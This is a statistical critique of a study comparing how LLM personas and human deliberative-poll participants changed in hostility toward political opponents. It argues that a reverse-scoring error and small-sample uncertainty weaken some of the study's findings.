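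The main results concern five statements about political opponents, such as that they "are not thinking clearly". The published human average is a 0.21-point fall in hostility, with a standard error of about 0.06. With groups of 13 and a within-group correlation of 0.15, the standard error would be 0.10, and the 95 percent interval would run from −0.41 to −0.01. Even without any small-group effect, a standard deviation of just 0.09 points between events would leave the direction of the human change in doubt.

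A scoring problem matters more than either. One of the five statements, that opponents have good reasons for their views, is favourable. Agreement with it rose by 1.01 points among the human participants, but the published average counts this rise as greater hostility. Reversing the scoring of that statement changes the results.

| Average change in hostility | As published | With the favourable statement reversed |
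|---|---|---|
| Human participants | −0.21 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | +0.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −1.31 |

The finding that GPT-5.1 moves in the wrong direction becomes stronger. Its change was 0.8 to 1.6 points more hostile than the human change on all five statements. The choice of event could plausibly explain a gap of 1.15 points only if the standard deviation between events were at least about 0.6 points.

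The finding that Gemini overshoots is much weaker with the statement reversed, because the ratio of Gemini's change to the human change drops from 6.5 in the published figures to 2.1. Gemini's hostility fell further than people's on three statements but rose slightly on the other two, where people's fell, so the five statements do not show that it generally overshoots. The overshoots that Wali and Tayyab also report for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 would need the same correction.

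They advise practitioners to run a small deliberative poll, estimate a model's overshoot from it, and scale down the model's changes accordingly. But the overshoot ratio is a poor basis for scaling when the human change in its denominator is small. Given the published interval for the human average, Gemini's ratio could be from 4 to 15, even without allowing for small groups or events. A small poll would give an even wider range. It would be safer to report the difference in points, and to estimate a scaling factor only on questions where people's opinions clearly moved.

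Individual changes are better evidence than the average that DeepSeek V3 is too rigid. On the statements about opponents, 97 percent of its answers changed by less than a point, compared with 24.5 percent of the human answers. Another event would be unlikely to close that gap. But some of the human movement may be inconsistent answering. A control group that took the survey twice without deliberating could measure this.

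Variation between events does not affect some of the comparisons. After the same briefings, GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile and Gemini's became less hostile. That difference involves no human data, so it would be just as large if the Dallas event had gone differently. But whether GPT-5.1 or Gemini is closer to people depends on the human result.

Wali and Tayyab acknowledge that the participants talked in moderated groups and questioned experts, while the models in the main experiment only received a briefing. More polls of the same kind would not remove this difference. If people become less hostile mainly because they meet their opponents, a model that perfectly imitated the effect of reading the briefing would still fail the test. Separating the effect of reading from the effect of discussion requires a group of people who read the briefing and answer the survey again without discussing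 it.
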